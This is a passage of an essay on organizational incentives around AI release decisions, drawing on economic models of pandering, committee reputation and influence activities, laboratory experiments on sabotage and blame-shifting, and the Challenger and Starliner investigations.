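Their numerical example fits a release decision well. A head of research has two AI models ready, and the company can release one. The first leads on public benchmarks. It is worth 7 to the company if it is reliable and 1 if it isn't. The second has ordinary scores but is safer in ways that are hard to show. It is worth 6 if its safeguards are excellent and 4 if they are only decent. The board knows these figures and thinks each model is equally likely to have its higher or lower value. Only the head of research knows the actual values,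 and he can't prove them. The board can also release nothing this quarter, which is worth 5.25 to the board and nothing to him.

Suppose he always recommended the better model. The benchmark leader is better only when it is worth 7, so the board would accept that recommendation. The safer model would be worth 6 or 4 when he recommended it, or 5 on average, so the board would rather wait. To get the safer model accepted at all, he can recommend it only when it is most valuable.

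| Benchmark leader | Safer model | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | The leader |
| 7 | 6 | The leader |
| 1 | 6 | The safer model |
| 1 | 4 | The leader 40% of the time, otherwise the safer model |

With some of the weaker cases gone, the safer model is worth 5.25 on average when he recommends it, the same as waiting. The board accepts it one time in four and always accepts the leader. In the last row, he is therefore indifferent between recommending the leader for a certain 1 and recommending the safer model for a 25% chance of 4.

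This hurts both sides. The company sometimes releases a model worth 1 when everyone would have preferred the one worth 4. He honestly recommends the safer model when it is worth 6 and the leader is worth only 1, but the board rejects it three times out of four. The board gets 5.7 on average, compared with 6 if he always chose the better model and the board accepted his choice.

The safer model is worth more on average (5, against 4 for the leader). But the leader benefits because it wins an honest comparison only when it is at its best, so a recommendation is better news about the leader than about the safer model. Che and colleagues call a project like the leader "conditionally better-looking".

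The board gets worse advice as it places more value on waiting. If waiting were worth 5, the head of research could be completely honest. At just under 5.5, he would recommend the leader in about two-thirds of the cases in the last row. Above 5.5, the board would ignore him and wait. A board that comes to value waiting slightly more may therefore release the bad version of the leader more often, unless it values waiting enough to ignore the advice.

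The board could let him choose, which would bring its expected value back to 6. Che and colleagues find that delegating the decision beats asking for advice whenever the advice involves pandering. But this works only if he ranks the two models as the board does. A research head who gets personal credit for a benchmark record might not, and both he and the board may give too little weight to harm suffered by outsiders. Che and colleagues also suggest that a decision-maker may be better off ignoring information that only compares the projects with each other. A board could refuse to look at benchmark scores, but the directors would probably read about them in the news.

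### Closing ranks

The models so far involve one person advising another. Release decisions usually go through a group, whose members also have to worry about how the group looks to others.

Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, model a project that goes ahead only if two experts both vote for it. Each expert is either competent, and correctly sees whether the project is good, or incompetent, and judges it no better than a coin toss would. Neither knows which kind they are. They care about the project and about whether outsiders consider them competent, but the outsiders never learn whether the decision was right.

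In this model, two competent experts always agree, so an open disagreement proves that at least one of them is incompetent. If outsiders initially give each expert a 50% chance of being competent, they will lower that to 33% after a disagreement and raise it to 60% after an agreement. Once the committee has decided, even the member who lost the argument does better by claiming to have agreed all along. Frederick Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said, "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

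Concern for reputation can also change the decision. Visser and Swank assume that the project looks like a bad idea at first, so it should go ahead only if both experts favour it. Outsiders who see a launch therefore know that the experts agreed, and rate each of them at 60%. If there is no launch, outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed, and rate each of them at 45%. Experts who care enough about the 15-point difference will sometimes launch even when their evidence conflicts.

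This effect doesn't always favour launching. If a project looks good at the outset, it takes agreement to stop it, so stopping it makes the committee look competent. A company that launches a new model every few months may be in that position, and its reviewers could gain from a bold cancellation. The effect disappears in larger committees where a simple majority of favourable opinions is the right standard, because a launch and a refusal then imply the same amount of agreement.

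For AI, the theory's weak point is its assumption that competent people never disagree. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often ambiguous, and outsiders who knew this would think less badly of a split committee. Still, real experts do seem to worry about how disagreement looks. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) examined a group of scientists who had to settle on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. Concerns about their credibility and authority shaped how they weighed reaching a consensus against reporting accurately how far they disagreed.

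Renes and Visser (2024) tested the theory in a laboratory in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*. Some participants formed two-person committees, and others rated the committees' ability. The raters did give higher marks to committees that took the risky decision. But committees whose pay depended on the ratings distorted their decisions no more often than committees whose pay didn't.

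### Lobbying, and rules that prevent it

People also try to sway decisions before anyone asks for their advice. Employees engage in "influence activities" when they use their time and information to turn a superior's decision in their favour. A product manager might spend a week preparing slides for the chief executive and arranging a demonstration of the features that work best. Even if everything he shows her is true, he could have spent that week improving the product, and she has heard mostly from someone who badly wants to launch.

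*An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1988) argues that a well-designed organization will first limit who can reach the decision-maker and take part in the decision, and change its decision criteria to favour people who do productive work. Such an organization will use financial incentives only as a last resort. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) recommends giving decision-makers less discretion, since nobody will lobby a manager who has no choice to make.

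The drawback of a fixed rule is that nobody can adjust the decision when the facts change. Suppose a company commits to releasing any model that answers fewer than 20% of the questions in a fixed test about weapons. A model scores 12%, but the day before launch a tester discovers that it answers nearly all of them when they are asked in Welsh. The launch still goes ahead, because the rule that kept the product manager from hurrying it also keeps the tester from stopping it. The company could allow exceptions for important new evidence, but then everyone who wants an exception will claim to have some. People may also lobby earlier, when the company chooses the questions and the 20% threshold.

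Milgrom recommends limiting discretion chiefly for decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organization as a whole. For example, a company can safely use seniority to decide who gets the best office. A release decision matters enormously to the company and to people outside it, so the case for limiting the chief executive's discretion is weaker. The case for limiting access is weaker for the same reason. A company that bars product managers from the final meeting may still want to let in the tester with the Welsh results.

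### Who should decide, and who should know

These theories conflict on who should make the decision. Prendergast expects the boss to take more decisions herself, while Che and colleagues would often have her delegate them. They differ because the advice is distorted for different reasons. If reviewers are copying the boss, she can reduce the problem by keeping her opinion to herself until they have reported. That doesn't prevent pandering, because the head of research is responding to benchmark scores that everyone can see.

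The models also differ on what an objection reveals about the person who makes it. In Boot and colleagues' model, an analyst who objects to a project that the boss strongly favours looks less talented, and no later outcome can correct that impression because a rejected project is never tried. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the person himself knows how accurate his information is, he may defy an instruction in order to look able. A company therefore can't assume that the reviewer who objects most often is the most honest.

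The sharpest disagreement is over whether outsiders should see what each reviewer thought. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that committees made to deliberate in the open will still hide their disagreements, because members will settle everything in a private meeting beforehand and put on a show of unity at the official one.

They found some support for this at the Federal Reserve. Until 1993, most members of the committee that sets US interest rates didn't know that the Fed was keeping tapes of their meetings. Then, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Members cast 35 dissenting votes in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, but only 13 in the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997. Spoken dissent from the chairman's proposals fell from 48 cases to 27.

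Dissent fell most steeply among the governors, who work together in Washington, from 16 votes to 2. Among the regional bank presidents it fell from 19 to 11. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors had their real exchange of ideas at a board meeting the day before the committee met, which the presidents did not attend. Swank and colleagues counted more meetings with surprising economic conditions after 1993 than before (eight, against five), which is evidence against the explanation that interest-rate decisions had simply become easier. Still, this is one committee with an unusually dominant chairman, Alan Greenspan, and other researchers attribute the change to members following his lead more closely once they knew the public would read the transcripts.

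Laboratory results are mixed. Renes and Visser let some committee members tell the raters how confident they were in their decision. About half the members whose pay depended on the ratings made statements that reflected what they knew, although theory predicts that everyone would claim to be confident, making the statements worthless. Raters who heard statements learned considerably more about the members' ability. Renes and Visser also describe two other experiments. In Fehrler and Hughes's, transparency led to worse decisions because members shared less information and became unwilling to change their minds. In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's, whether transparency was the better policy depended on how able and how biased the members were.

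A company could try to avoid the problem by collecting reviewers' opinions anonymously. In Boot and colleagues' model, weak analysts would then have no reason to hide a bad result, because the boss couldn't hold it against them. But the analysts in that model do the work whatever they are paid. Prendergast's tester makes an effort only if he is rewarded for it, and the boss can't reward him without knowing which report he wrote.

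## Laboratory experiments on sabotage, bad news and blame

In the models of rivalry and advice, people harm a colleague or hide a bad result when they benefit from it. Researchers can test this assumption in a laboratory, where they set the rewards and record every choice. None of the experiments below involved an AI company, and most of the subjects were students.

### Miscounting a rival's envelopes

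Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, asked 160 students, in rooms of eight, to prepare letters for 30 minutes. Each student filled in a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter in a box. Then everyone walked round the room, counted the envelopes in the other boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each. A supervisor did the same. The researchers also hired a letter carrier from the US Postal Service to get a neutral count.

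Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate, but the best in the room also won $25. Under both schemes, pay normally depended only on the supervisor's count and rating. In a third set of rooms, pay and the $25 prize depended on the average of all assessments, including rivals', so a student could win by marking everyone else down.

| | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
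|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| $25 prize, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| $25 prize, rivals' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The prize alone raised output by about 1.1 envelopes, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). When rivals' assessments counted too, output fell by about 2.5 envelopes, to less than students made with no prize. These figures come from the working paper, and the published article (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010) reports the same pattern.

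When the assessments counted, students marked down the quality of their rivals' work even if the rival had made no more envelopes than they had. They were more cautious about the count, which anyone could check, and systematically understated it only for rivals who had made more. They reported a lead of four envelopes as about three. This fits the prediction that saboteurs target the most able rival. Some of the sabotage was blatant, with nine of the roughly 280 counts given as zero.

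Students competing for the prize marked each other down by two envelopes when doing so could help them win, and still by almost one when only the supervisor's assessment counted. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competition itself, and not only the prize money, made people ungenerous, although the evidence for the smaller effect is weak (p = 0.09).

Only 60% of the students whose rivals could affect their pay said they had expected an honest count. Once Carpenter and colleagues took these expectations into account, the drop in quality-adjusted output disappeared. They concluded that students worked less because they expected their rivals to cheat them. This is plausible, but the students were asked what they had expected only at the end, after they had assessed each other. A student who had cheated a rival, or had not worked very hard, might find it comforting to say they had expected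 to be cheated.

If Carpenter and colleagues are right, much of the harm from sabotage comes from people working less because they expect to be sabotaged. A safety team might run fewer tests because it expects a rival to misreport the results, and no investigator would find an act of sabotage to explain the missing tests.

### Calling it sabotage

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment linking sabotage to the pay gap, 336 students played in groups of four for 30 rounds. One student in each group acted as the employer and chose how much to pay the other three and how much more the winner would get. In most versions, each worker then chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much to sabotage, which lowered the output of both colleagues. Effort and sabotage both cost the worker money.

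The standard theory predicts 8.3 extra units of sabotage for every 100 units added to the pay gap, but the students added about 4.1. Their effort fell even further short of the prediction, rising by 11 units instead of 29. Sabotage still averaged 5.7 when everyone got the same pay and sabotaging could only cost the students money. Spite, boredom or confusion about the rules might explain this.

The instructions for the basic version used neutral language, and workers chose two numbers called A and B. In another version, the instructions described an employer, employees, work and "sabotage", and average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. The word "sabotage" may not explain the whole drop, because the rest of the vocabulary changed too. With equal pay, sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3, but with unequal pay, which made sabotage profitable, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be chance.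 A code of conduct that condemns sabotage by name might therefore have little effect on two executives competing for the same job.

Letting all four players send each other messages helped more, and average sabotage fell to 4.4. Employers chose equal pay 60% of the time, compared with 29% without messages, and workers responded with more effort. But the direct effect of messages on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when players had no future dealings with the group to protect. An executive who plans to leave after a launch is in much the same position.

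### Letting someone else decide

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people can escape blame by handing a decision to someone else. They ran seven versions of a game with 920 students in Zurich.

Four players share 20 points, each worth about $2.40 in most versions. Player A can choose a fair split, which gives everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gives 9 each to A and B and 1 each to two receivers. A can instead pass the choice to B, who can't refuse it. One receiver, picked at random, may then pay a point to take away up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. Before learning what happened, receivers must say how they would punish each possible outcome, including who made the choice.

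In a company, A might be a chief executive and B a head of product, both of whom gain from an early launch. The receivers would be the people who bear the risk.

| Version | What happened | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main game | A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Main game | A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A can delegate only to a die | A chose the unfair split | 4.64 | 0.35 |
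| A can delegate only to a die | The die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A can only be fair or delegate | A delegated and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Ten rounds | A chose the unfair split | 3.43 | 0.50 |
| Ten rounds | A delegated and B chose it | 0.86 | 3.09 |

In the main game, A escaped more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair split by delegating. The students playing A seem to have foreseen this, since 56% of them delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers couldn't. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning A an average of 5.9 points after punishment, compared with 4.8 for choosing the fair split and 4.7 for the unfair one.

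Receivers did not learn to punish delegators more harshly over the ten rounds, though the share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

Letting A delegate didn't make unfair splits more common when receivers could punish, because most B players chose the fair split. Unfair splits occurred in 38% of groups when A had to decide and 39% when A could delegate. But A couldn't choose B, whereas a chief executive who picks the delegate can choose someone likely to say yes.

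The version with the die resembles a release decision, because approving a model creates a risk of harm rather than certain harm. A knew that the die had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Receivers took 2.98 points from A if the die chose the unfair split but only 0.56 if it chose the fair one, although A had made the same decision in both cases. Similarly, an executive who approves a risky model can expect little blame if it happens to cause no harm.

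### How much blame each person gets

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a formula that divides blame according to how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad outcome, given how people usually behave.

In the version where A can only be fair or delegate, a separate group of students guessed that 62% of A players would delegate and that 39% of B players would then be unfair. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair split is therefore 0.62 × 0.39, or 24%. It rises to 39% if A delegates, and to 100% if B then chooses the unfair split. A has added 15 of the 76 percentage points and B has added 61, so A bears 20% of the responsibility and B 80%.

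A actually received 35% of the punishment given to the two of them. The formula is approximate, but it explained 42% of the variation in punishment across the one-round games, compared with 21% for a measure based only on the outcome and 29% for one based only on intentions.

The formula implies that handing a decision to a known yes-man should offer little protection from blame. If people expected 90% of B players to be unfair, and the same share of A players to delegate, A would bear 77% of the responsibility.

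Acting through an intermediary may reduce blame even when the intermediary has no real choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which a player could either split $10 with a recipient or take up to $10 from an intermediary. The intermediary then split the money instead, but had to keep at least as much as the player had taken. If the player took the full $10, the intermediary had to leave the recipient with nothing. An onlooker who saw all this still punished that player less than one who had kept the $10 directly. A safety lead with no real power to refuse a launch might therefore still reduce the blame that falls on the chief executive.

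### Letting someone else break the news

Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018) used the same fair and unfair splits, but in euros, with 868 participants in Spain. The decision-maker always chose the split, and in the main version could either announce it or leave that to a spokesperson, who gained equally from an unfair split.

Receivers punished both people more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair split, apparently because of the message spokespeople chose. Whoever made the announcement had to pick one of two ready-made messages, one expressing emotional regret and the other a rational need for the money. Spokespeople were more likely to choose regret, which drew more punishment. When announcements were in the same style, punishment did not depend on who delivered them.

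Garofalo and Rott think receivers saw the regretful message as an attempt to shift blame. In support of this, neither the messenger nor the message mattered when the rules forced receivers to punish both people equally. But the experiment offered a choice between two sentences, while real spokespeople write their own statements, so it provides little evidence about how well a skilled spokesperson would do.

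On this evidence, a chief executive who wants to avoid blame for a release would do better to let the head of safety make the decision than to make it and have the head of safety announce it.

### Admitting that a project is poor

In the experiments on blame, everyone could see what had happened. A reviewer with bad test results can also keep quiet about them.

In *Project selection with biased advice*, Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025) studied people who compete for the same budget. Each of two agents has a project that only they can assess. In the basic version, a project has a 90% chance of being poor and worth $2, and a 10% chance of being good and worth $10. Each agent tells a decision-maker whether their project is good or poor. She can accept one project or wait for both agents to draw new ones. She and the winning agent each receive what the project is worth, and the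 other agent gets nothing.

An agent with a poor project has a reason to admit it, because the next one might be good. Suppose the other agent is honest and the decision-maker accepts only projects that an agent calls good. An agent who admits to a poor project stays in the game if the other project is also poor, which happens 90% of the time, and then has an even chance of eventually winning $10. Honesty is therefore worth 0.9 × $5, or $4.50, on average. An agent who lies wins 95% of the time, but only $2, so lying is worth $1.90.

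In the first experiment, with 277 participants, about 85% of reports on poor projects in this version were honest. Raising the value of a poor project from $2 to $5 made lying slightly more profitable than honesty ($4.75 against $4.50), and the honest share fell to about 51%. Adding a third agent instead lowered the share from 85% to about 72%. Honesty was still more profitable in that case, but by a smaller margin, because another agent was more likely to have a good project and end the game.

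These results suggest that incentives influence how honest people are but don't fully determine it. About half the reports were honest even when lying paid more, and some people lied even when it cost them money. In a second experiment, 154 agents repeated the task ten times with changing partners and became less truthful over time. Agents who expected their competitors to lie also responded more strongly to the incentives so, as with the envelopes, people seem to behave worse when they expect others to.

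An AI company might get less honest reports when three teams compete for one launch slot than when two do. It might get more honest ones by promising a team that withdraws a weak model a good chance at the next slot. However, nobody in the experiment could permanently damage their reputation, and a poor project still had some value for everyone who accepted it, whereas a dangerous AI model could do much more harm than good.

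### Speaking up about a failing software project

Researchers who study software projects call the reluctance to report bad news the "mum effect". They usually test it by giving people a written story about a troubled project and asking what they would do.

In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied how much damage silence would do and how much wrongdoing the subject had seen. They explained a significant part of the variation in people's reluctance to report, and found some differences between reporting inside the organization and outside it.

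Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, closely replicated the experiment. They confirmed that people who think bad news should be reported feel more responsible for reporting it, but only within the organization. However, people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the opposite of the original finding. Seeing a project as riskier also didn't necessarily make people more likely to say that someone should report the bad news. An AI company therefore can't assume that staff who take a danger seriously will tell their manager about it.

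People seem to speak up more when they can blame someone else. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, told subjects about a project with an outside supplier. They concluded that a client's employee may be more likely to report a problem if the supplier is at fault, as long as the supplier can't hide the problem completely. Blame avoidance can therefore expose a problem, although the person reporting it may exaggerate the supplier's part. A tester at an AI company might similarly report a flaw in a bought-in filter sooner than a flaw in one built by a friend at the company.

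The chance to shift blame may affect people's willingness to report bad news differently in different countries. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, ran a role-playing experiment in the United States and South Korea. The chance to shift blame had a significant effect on the Americans' willingness to report but not on the Koreans'. Without that chance, the two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to report.

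Employees can also be less willing to raise a problem when their colleagues know about it than when only they know. Hussain and colleagues found this effect even after allowing for whether employees felt safe speaking up and thought it would help, according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019). This is one argument for making a named person responsible for raising a problem.

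According to *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014), which included a laboratory experiment, people tend to ignore bad news from someone who doesn't seem credible or whose job doesn't include reporting it. An engineer who happens to notice a flaw in a model may therefore be ignored because reporting such flaws isn't part of their job.

### From students to executives

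These experiments usually assigned participants to different rules at random. If students delegate three times as often when receivers can punish them, the threat of punishment is a more likely explanation than a difference between the groups. The direction of such effects is therefore fairly trustworthy, but their size in a boardroom is unknown.

Results from students seem to apply to working adults too. Hussain and colleagues got similar results from 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. Sajeev and Crnković's *Will They Report It?* surveyed graduate students of software engineering, 70% of whom had held jobs. The students said they would tell a supervisor about a problem but were undecided about going higher, and work experience made no difference to their answers. Executives may differ, however, because they have reached their posts by winning a long series of contests. They may be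 more willing than most people to obstruct a rival, or better at winning without doing so.

Bartling and Fischbacher's subjects went home with around $20, while an executive may be competing for millions. A larger prize makes sabotage more tempting, but an executive who gets caught also has more to lose. *Sabotage in Tournaments* describes a study by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta of a rule change in professional football that increased the reward for winning a match. Both attacking play and signs of sabotage, such as yellow cards, tended to increase. Well-paid professionals therefore seem to respond to larger rewards in the same direction as students, although referees watch footballers more closely than anyone watches executives.

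Anonymity could also distort the results in either direction. Strangers who will never meet again can cheat each other without fear of revenge, which should make laboratory behaviour worse than office behaviour. But strangers also have no old grudges to settle or favours to return. The software studies have a different weakness, since their subjects only say what they would do, and promising to report a failing project is easy with no boss to upset.

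The games also make blame unusually simple. Receivers know who made each decision, and the people harmed do the punishing. After a harmful AI release, the public might not know who approved it, and the board that decides the executives' future might itself have wanted the launch.

### Testing strategic endorsement

None of these experiments tests strategic endorsement. The agents in Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment recommend only their own projects, and the students in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment could rate their rivals generously but had no career reason to do so.

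Delgado-Vega and Shaver's model would be a good basis for a direct test. Two subjects would compete for a $10 prize, one as the proposer and the other as the rival, and a computer would play the board. As in the coding agent example, the project would succeed 50% of the time with the rival's help and 17% of the time after sabotage.

To separate career motives from sincere support, the rival should lose $2 if the project succeeds. A rival who cared only about money would then expect to earn the following:

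| Rival's rating | If he helps | If he sabotages | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $4.00 | −$0.34 | Helps |
| 0.50 | $4.00 | $7.96 | Sabotages |
| 0.70 | $9.00 | $7.96 | Helps |

Some people would help out of kindness, so the experiment needs a comparison group in which a coin toss awards the prize and helping can only cost the rival money. If rivals with ratings of 0.40 and 0.70 helped much more often than the comparison group, and those rated 0.50 did not, career concerns would be the likely reason. In a further group, the board would see only whether the project succeeded. The model predicts that rivals at all three ratings would then sabotage it.

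The experiment would resemble a release review more closely if it showed the rival the result of a private safety test and replaced the offer of help with a signature. Researchers could then measure how often people signed after seeing a bad result, and whether they did so more often when signing could win them the prize. If the board were made up of people instead of a computer, researchers could also test whether boards give too much credit for a signature.

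## Investigations of launch decisions and product failures outside AI

Experiments can show that people will shift blame or hide bad news when they benefit from it, but not how often they do so at work. After a serious failure, investigators can sometimes read the memos and question everyone who attended the meetings. In each of the non-AI cases below, people had to judge whether something was ready, or report on it to the people making that judgment.

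### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint, and cold made the rubber stiff and slow to close a gap.

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the space shuttle's boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The evening before the Challenger launch, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, 34 engineers and managers from both organizations discussed the cold by telephone. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, later questioned the main participants, so there is little dispute about what happened on the call.

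Thiokol's engineers, among them Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when more gas had blown past the seals than on any other. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, presented their position to NASA as the company's recommendation.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, replied that the evidence didn't support a limit of 53°F, since gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F. He objected to setting a new launch rule the night before a launch and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

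A Thiokol manager then asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson went over their evidence again and gave up when the managers stopped responding. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

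When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that the launch could go ahead. Marshall asked for the recommendation in writing, and a Thiokol vice-president signed and faxed it. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. He said he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry. Nobody told the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

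### Was it politics?

The Rogers Commission concluded in June 1986 that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol was negotiating a new contract with NASA at the time. Nobody disputes the reversal, but the commission inferred the motive, and the managers maintained that they had judged the evidence on its merits.

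A House of Representatives committee reviewed the accident later that year and put less weight on that night. It blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had failed to fix a joint they knew was faulty.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had followed the safety rules. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to the schedule, but she changed her mind after years of studying the documents and interview transcripts.

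Vaughan calls her explanation "the normalization of deviance". A shuttle comes back with a damaged seal, which the design doesn't allow for. Engineers study the damage, find a reason to think the joint still has enough margin, and formally accept the risk. The next flight returns safely, which seems to prove them right. When slightly worse damage turns up, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted rather than with the original design. Thiokol's engineers took part in this for years. Boisjoly warned in a July 1985 memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe, but the company went on clearing its boosters for flight.

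On this view, Marshall's managers applied their usual standard that night. They expected engineers to back a recommendation with numbers, and Thiokol's engineers couldn't say at what temperature the seals would fail. Vaughan also argues that an ambitious manager would have had no reason to launch a shuttle he expected to explode, since an accident would hurt him far more than a delay.

That last argument proves less than it seems to. A manager might think an explosion very unlikely but be certain that a delay would annoy his customer. He would then have a career reason to accept weak arguments for launching, even if he never knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

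Vaughan's account of the years before the call is convincing, but it explains less about the half-hour break, when Lund changed his recommendation although the test results stayed the same. Lund testified that NASA had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that this time he seemed to need proof that it wasn't. He gave way to pressure, but his testimony doesn't show whether he was protecting his own position or his company's business, or had come to doubt his engineers' case.

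Marshall's silence towards its superiors is just as hard to interpret. The commission was troubled by Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself. Marshall may have done this to protect its reputation, but its managers said they had settled the matter at their own level and that the rules didn't require them to report it.

There is good evidence that people had grown used to a dangerous fault before the Challenger launch and that a supplier gave way to its customer. The evidence that anyone was seeking credit or avoiding blame is much weaker, so "politics" is the wrong word for most of what happened. An AI company could also grow used to a danger without any scheming if each new model did slightly worse on a safety test than the last and reviewers kept comparing it with the previous model.

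### Starliner's first crew

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would still have one spacecraft if it had to ground the other. SpaceX began regular flights in 2020. Boeing's Starliner first carried a crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024.

As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of them, and Starliner docked. After a summer of tests, NASA sent it home without its crew. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after nine months on a trip that NASA had planned to last 8 to 14 days.

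NASA published a partly redacted investigation of the flight on 19 February 2026. Its chapter on how people made decisions draws on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*.

Investigators criticized the decision to launch Starliner with a crew. Thrusters had failed on both earlier, uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk of more failures without establishing that the thrusters could withstand the heat they would be exposed to. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, a launch was scheduled within the next six months.

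Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, summarized the findings in a letter to staff, quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026). Many witnesses believed that managers in the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office responsible for Starliner, "could only succeed if Starliner launched". This belief is the clearest sign of career concerns in the case, but the managers may have seen their own position differently.

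### "Pushing a rock uphill"

The second decision was how to bring the crew home. Leaders of the program and of Boeing's team seemed set on using Starliner from the start, and many colleagues thought them too quick to dismiss unresolved technical concerns. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces the investigators' account of how this affected dissent. "Why bother?" one interviewee remembered people saying. "He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Another compared arguing the opposite case to "pushing a rock uphill". Some thought optimistic presentations of the data were closer to lobbying than analysis. The investigators concluded that people had stopped speaking up because the leaders appeared to have made up their minds before hearing everyone.

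The meetings were often hostile. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quoted officials who described yelling and "the ugliest environment that I've been in". One said the teams had no clear way to resolve a conflict. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) mentions people berating safety engineers on muted microphones. Because the mission managers published no agenda, staff felt they had to attend every meeting in case it decided the crew's return, which left them too little time to study the data.

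Investigators found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout the 2024 Boeing Starliner flight. But some people outside Boeing and the program, who also felt the most excluded, told them that safety wasn't as central as it should have been, as Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut* reported.

As on the Challenger call, people disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Some engineers felt that they had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said NASA should have ruled out a return on Starliner "unless and until" engineers could ensure that the failures wouldn't recur. According to Clark (2025), in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, many of those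 involved instead saw their job as finding a way to bring the crew back on it.

Some interviewees offered habit, rather than ambition, as an explanation. Several of the leaders had worked on the shuttle, which usually had no safe place to wait in orbit and no other vehicle to bring its crew home, so they may have assumed that they had to accept the risk of returning.

The cautious side won in the end. It included the Technical Authorities, engineering and safety officials whom NASA made independent of its programs after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003. They and others had to appeal to the formal decision process to get more analysis before the final decision. When the spacecraft flew home without a crew, another thruster failed, leaving only one that could move it in that direction. If that one had failed too, a crew would have died. The objections therefore helped keep a crew out of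 danger, although a calmer process might have settled the matter sooner.

### Keeping two providers

The investigators traced the flight's problems to three root causes. NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely to understand the spacecraft, Boeing's design let the thrusters run outside their tested conditions, and the program wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk. When NASA released the findings, it conceded that the aim of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission".

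According to Roulette, NASA officials worried that Boeing might leave the program, so they were reluctant to challenge its interpretation of the data or act on engineers' concerns. NASA's dependence on Boeing therefore made the company harder to supervise.

Having a second spacecraft is a sensible public goal, and pursuing it isn't internal politics in itself. It can also protect astronauts, as it did when Wilmore and Williams came home on the other spacecraft. But a manager who wants a launch for the sake of his career can cite that goal as easily as a colleague who cares only about the station.

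### The mishap that nobody declared

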